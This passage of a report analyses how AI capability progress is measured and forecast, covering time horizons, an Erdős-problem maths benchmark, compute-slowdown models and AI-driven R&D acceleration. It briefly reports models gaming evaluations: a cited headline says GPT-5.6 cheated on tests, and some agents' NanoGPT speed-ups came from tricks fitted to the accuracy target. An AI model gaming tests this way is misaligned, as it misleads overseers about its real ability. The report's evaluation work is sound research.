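The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 129 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

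METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Epoch AI's index is consistent with that judgment, with values of 161.1 for Sol and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI supplied most of the other scores METR relied on and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

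#### Time horizons without written reasoning

Another way to separate ability from spending is to stop models from reasoning in writing before they answer. *Think Fast* measured time horizons under this restriction. Its median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon on the same tasks is already between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks. Astra wrote no reasoning, so the gain can't have come from writing more of it, which makes this unusually good evidence that the model itself improved. Astra may still use more computation per token than earlier models did.

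### Problems that nobody had solved

Open research problems leave plenty of room for scores to rise, and a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures drawn from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, chose some of the most interesting and difficult of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

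GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, which is a small difference. If all five models had been equally good and the two solutions had been randomly distributed among their 340 attempts, both would have been Astra's about 4% of the time. But Astra solved one of the problems in all six attempts Epoch AI made with it, and the other in all four, so its success was not a fluke. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, and a model able to solve each one half the time would still have failed both 25% of the time.

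Extra tokens also do not explain Astra's win over Sol, since its tokens cost about twice as much and $300 bought about half as many. However, the budgets did not match exactly, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The harness used Sol's lower rates, which allowed Astra to spend up to $572 on an attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom later counted only the solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded one that cost $405. Even so, Astra had paced its work for a larger budget than intended.

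At $300 per attempt, Astra could do something that the other four models did not, but this does not establish that their maximum is lower. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that every attempt by the other models ended because the budget ran out, so their score curves stop at $300 and nobody knows where they would level off.

#### What the extra solutions add

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different harness settings. Together with the two solutions from the benchmark run, this brought the total to five:

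| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The three added solutions each cost more than $300, so the benchmark's cost limit excluded them. They raise the lower bound on Astra's maximum from two problems to five. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with roughly $10,000 per problem solved in the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them.

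Comparing these five solutions with the other models' zero would be unfair, because Epoch AI made the extra attempts only with Astra. A fairer comparison would give the four other models the same chance on the five solved problems. Giving each model four attempts per problem, with a limit of $1,400 per attempt, would cost at most $112,000, about half of what Epoch AI spent on Astra. As of October 29, 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared, so the solutions should not be in their training data.

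Astra's five solutions may understate its mathematical ability, because it had to write each proof in Lean as well as find it. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

#### Solutions announced by developers

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. These solutions confirm that the problems were within reach, but the increase from 5 to 17 is not a rate of progress, because Epoch AI's figures come from runs with known costs and failures, while the total of 17 includes solutions from any source.

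Announcements usually leave out failed attempts. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra in August, one of its researchers acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many of these there were, what the failures cost or how much people had helped. Ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a far more reliable system than ten in 2,000. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI solutions to open problems an existence proof, meaning they show that AI can do such work but not how often.

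A first solution may also come long after models became able to find it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that Sol and Fable had since proved one of the ten results, in algebra, in their ordinary chat interfaces. Apparently nobody had asked them to before. Knowing that a problem has a solution is some help, because it tells people which problems are worth the effort. But if the report is right, older models could already prove at least one of the results that made Astra look like a major advance.

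### What each kind of trend supports

Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon both rose far beyond their margins of error between 2023 and early 2026, but neither fully excludes the effect of higher spending. The results without written reasoning and the flattened curves on FrontierMath help to exclude it. Together, these findings are strong evidence that maximum capability has risen. The rate of increase is much less certain, especially since spring 2026, when the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

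| Series | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed score | An existing level of performance has become cheaper | The maximum has risen |
| Score at a fixed budget | The same money buys better performance | An older system could not catch up by spending more, or a flat score means that the maximum has stopped rising |
| Record score | The maximum is at least this high with the harness used | The ability is new, or a flat record on a saturated test means that progress has stopped |
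| Time horizon | Models succeed on longer software tasks, through greater reach, reliability or both | Precise values above 16 hours on METR's current tasks, or equal success in other kinds of work |
| Joined index | The best models have improved across many tests, including new ones that replace saturated ones | Equal steps are equally important, or the improvement came without higher spending |
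| First solutions | At least one system can solve the problem | How often it succeeds, what a success usually costs, or that earlier systems could not have done it |

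## What goes wrong when forecasts confuse efficiency with capability?

Many forecasts of AI capability start from effective compute. Forecasters multiply the yearly growth in physical training compute by the yearly efficiency gain from better methods, then compound the result. Some estimates of that gain are based on models that only match the performance of older ones, so forecasters have to check what each estimate measures.

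The choice of figure matters a great deal. This table assumes that physical compute grows fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years.

| Yearly saving from methods | Saving over two years | Growth in effective compute over two years | Time to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 225 times | 3.4 years |
| 16 times | 256 times | 6,400 times | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 90,000 times | 1.6 years |

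The rates of 16 and 60 are Scher's estimates of catch-up progress, which include distilled models. Before using them to project the frontier, a forecaster has to show that the savings hold in the largest training runs and don't depend on distillation.

A forecaster also needs to know how much capability a given increase in effective compute adds. The record on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year (5 × 3), each tenfold increase added about 12 points. If it grew 300-fold a year (5 × 60), each tenfold increase added fewer than 6. Both rates give the same forecast of 14 points a year if the trend continues. But a forecaster who mistakenly combines 300-fold growth with 12 points per tenfold increase will predict about 29 points a year, twice the pace Epoch AI measured.

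The rate does matter if the growth of compute changes. If physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before, the record would rise by about 6 points a year at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one. But methods might not keep improving at the same pace, because researchers need compute to find better ones.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon. It has two equations:

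time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

C is training compute and A is the compute multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, more experiments make methods improve faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

The forecast follows in three steps.

1. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady rates up to 2025. In the model, this implies that F is a power law, so each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The estimated exponent is 0.454, which makes that factor about 2.8.
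2. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so methods improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If E stops growing, improvements continue but get slower and slower.
3. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the growth rate of the horizon is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, times the growth rate of all research compute.

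With these numbers, ten times as much research compute eventually makes the horizon about 7.7 times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and better methods found through the additional experiments contribute a further factor of 2.7.

If training compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14. A forecaster who halved compute growth but assumed that better methods would keep reducing the compute needed at the same yearly rate would lower the horizon's forecast growth rate by only about a quarter.

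Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. In the resulting forecast, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

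The evidence for the power law is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share methods. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, but the curve flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. When the team allowed for diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made less difference, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

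The same data imply that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. This figure is more relevant to the frontier than a catch-up rate, because Whitfill and colleagues start from the growth of METR's horizons and subtract the growth that larger training runs explain. The figure also includes improvements made after pre-training. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 37 times a year, which excludes a rate of 60 but not 16.

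The model's most important assumption is that compute rather than labour limits research. This rules out in advance a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips, so the projected delays are not evidence against one. Judging how likely it is requires looking at what AI already contributes to AI research.

### A 52-fold speed-up and a 1.5% one

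Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

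The small model finishes training sooner but is no better, so this is an efficiency gain for that model. It is also a better result for Claude, because the newer version found far larger savings than the older one on a task with no top score. Anthropic doesn't give the budget for each attempt, so some of the difference between versions may come from higher spending.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Even if the same speed-up were possible in real projects, it would apply to only part of the work. If the code accounted for half of a project's running time, making it 52 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.96 times as fast.

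In a July 2026 study, METR tested six AI models on a task with little room left for improvement. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight specified chips. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR started the models from the 78th record, 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments.

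Re-testing showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains from Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were noise. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks that fitted the exact accuracy target too closely, such as stopping at the first check that reached it.

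The contest itself measures cost at a fixed result. But METR's main question was whether agents or people achieve more for the same money, which compares results at a fixed spend. From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at roughly $2,500. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people start to do better. The two best agents had horizons of $3,300 and $2,300, but these depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

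| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness could reduce this considerably. But that would mostly move the agents' curves to the left. METR expects little change in the expenditure horizons and thinks the largest speed-up would probably stay the same. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and once they had found the improvements available that way, spending more helped little. This is also why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, since both runs tend to find the same improvements.

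A forecaster who expected AI research to become ten times as productive once these agents cost a tenth as much would therefore be wrong about this task. People could still find improvements that the agents missed, either on their own or with the agents' help, though METR did not test people and agents working together.

A method that makes training a small model more efficient can still help with frontier models. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a method for updating a model during training, and developers have since adopted it widely. Someone has to try such a method in a large training run to know how much it improves the best model.

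Anthropic also reports a case in which agents got a better result than human researchers, but not a cheaper one. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% for about $18,000 of compute, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a 40-hour week for each researcher would cost $12,000 in total, so lower cost doesn't explain the agents' result. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

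### Is AI development itself getting faster?

Finding out whether AI is speeding up progress at the frontier requires measuring how quickly the best models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This doesn't contradict the 52-fold figure, because a company can run one kind of code many times faster while its models improve at nearly the old pace.

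METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main finding, which is about better results rather than lower costs: since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

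METR's overall estimate is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. For example, if the normal pace was a quarter faster than the one METR used, the acceleration would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

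The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these make the steeper trend much harder to dismiss.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, less than double.

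Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly. METR reports that, in the published version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

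Anthropic then changed its position. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which the company says it has met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A document from the day before says that Claude Mythos 5.2 has probably not met it. The filing is partly a forecast, so it doesn't show that current models have doubled the pace. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

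If METR is right, the finding conflicts with the compute-slowdown model, in which capability can accelerate only if compute does. The conflict is only partial, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, while the model also counts compute used for experiments. But if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, compute was not the only limit on research, and slower growth in compute might delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

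The NanoGPT result is easier to reconcile with METR's finding. METR tested agents working alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Anthropic's newest models are also stronger than the ones METR ran on NanoGPT.

Other popular figures measure staff activity or self-reported productivity, not a lower cost for the same result or a better result. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regards as very weak evidence. A forecaster who multiplied training compute by 8 or 12 would be mistaking more activity for better models.

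### What do forecasts miss if they ignore efficiency?

Forecasts can also go wrong by ignoring falling costs, which determine who can use a capability and how soon, even when maximum capability stays the same. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect. Suppose a capability first costs $10,000 per success. If that cost falls fivefold a year, someone with $100 can afford it in a little under three years. If it falls twelvefold a year, that takes about 22 months. The number of people who can misuse the capability, or defend against it, may grow enormously in that time even if the best system doesn't improve.

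Sometimes a developer's controls, rather than price, keep people from misusing a model. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost at most about $80 a run, which almost anyone could pay, but a developer that runs its own model can refuse requests or close accounts. It loses this control once people can download and run a model with the same ability, so forecasts of misuse also need to consider how far open-weight models are behind.

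The usual measure is a lag in time. If the best open-weight model reaches a score today that a closed model first reached six months ago, it lags by six months. The same measure works for cheap closed models. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, lags by five months on Epoch AI's index.

A lag in months doesn't show the size of the capability gap. When the frontier advances 14 index points a year, a six-month lag corresponds to 7 points. If the frontier moved 1.9 times as fast, the same lag would correspond to about 13 points, so open-weight developers would seem to be keeping up even though the gap had nearly doubled.

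The score gap and the time lag can even move in opposite directions. Suppose frontier scores stop rising for a year while open-weight models close half of the 7-point gap. The open-weight models would then be at a level the frontier passed three months before it stalled, so the lag would have grown from six months to 15 even though the gap had halved.

The lag of open-weight models also depends on which closed models are counted. Outsiders can compare open-weight models only with closed models whose scores are public, and METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that were better than anything the company had released. The lag behind the frontier is therefore longer than the lag measured from public scores. However, someone worried about misuse may care more about when a capability first became available to outsiders.

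A short lag doesn't show that open-weight developers could take the lead, either. They may be catching up partly by distilling closed models, in which case their progress would slow if those models stopped improving or stayed secret. Tuning to well-known tests can also make the lag look shorter than it is on unfamiliar work.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is most useful for planning when it is measured for a specific ability, such as completing a network attack, rather than averaged over many benchmarks. If a closed model gains that ability today and open-weight models usually follow nine months later, defenders have about nine months to prepare, even if the frontier makes no further progress.
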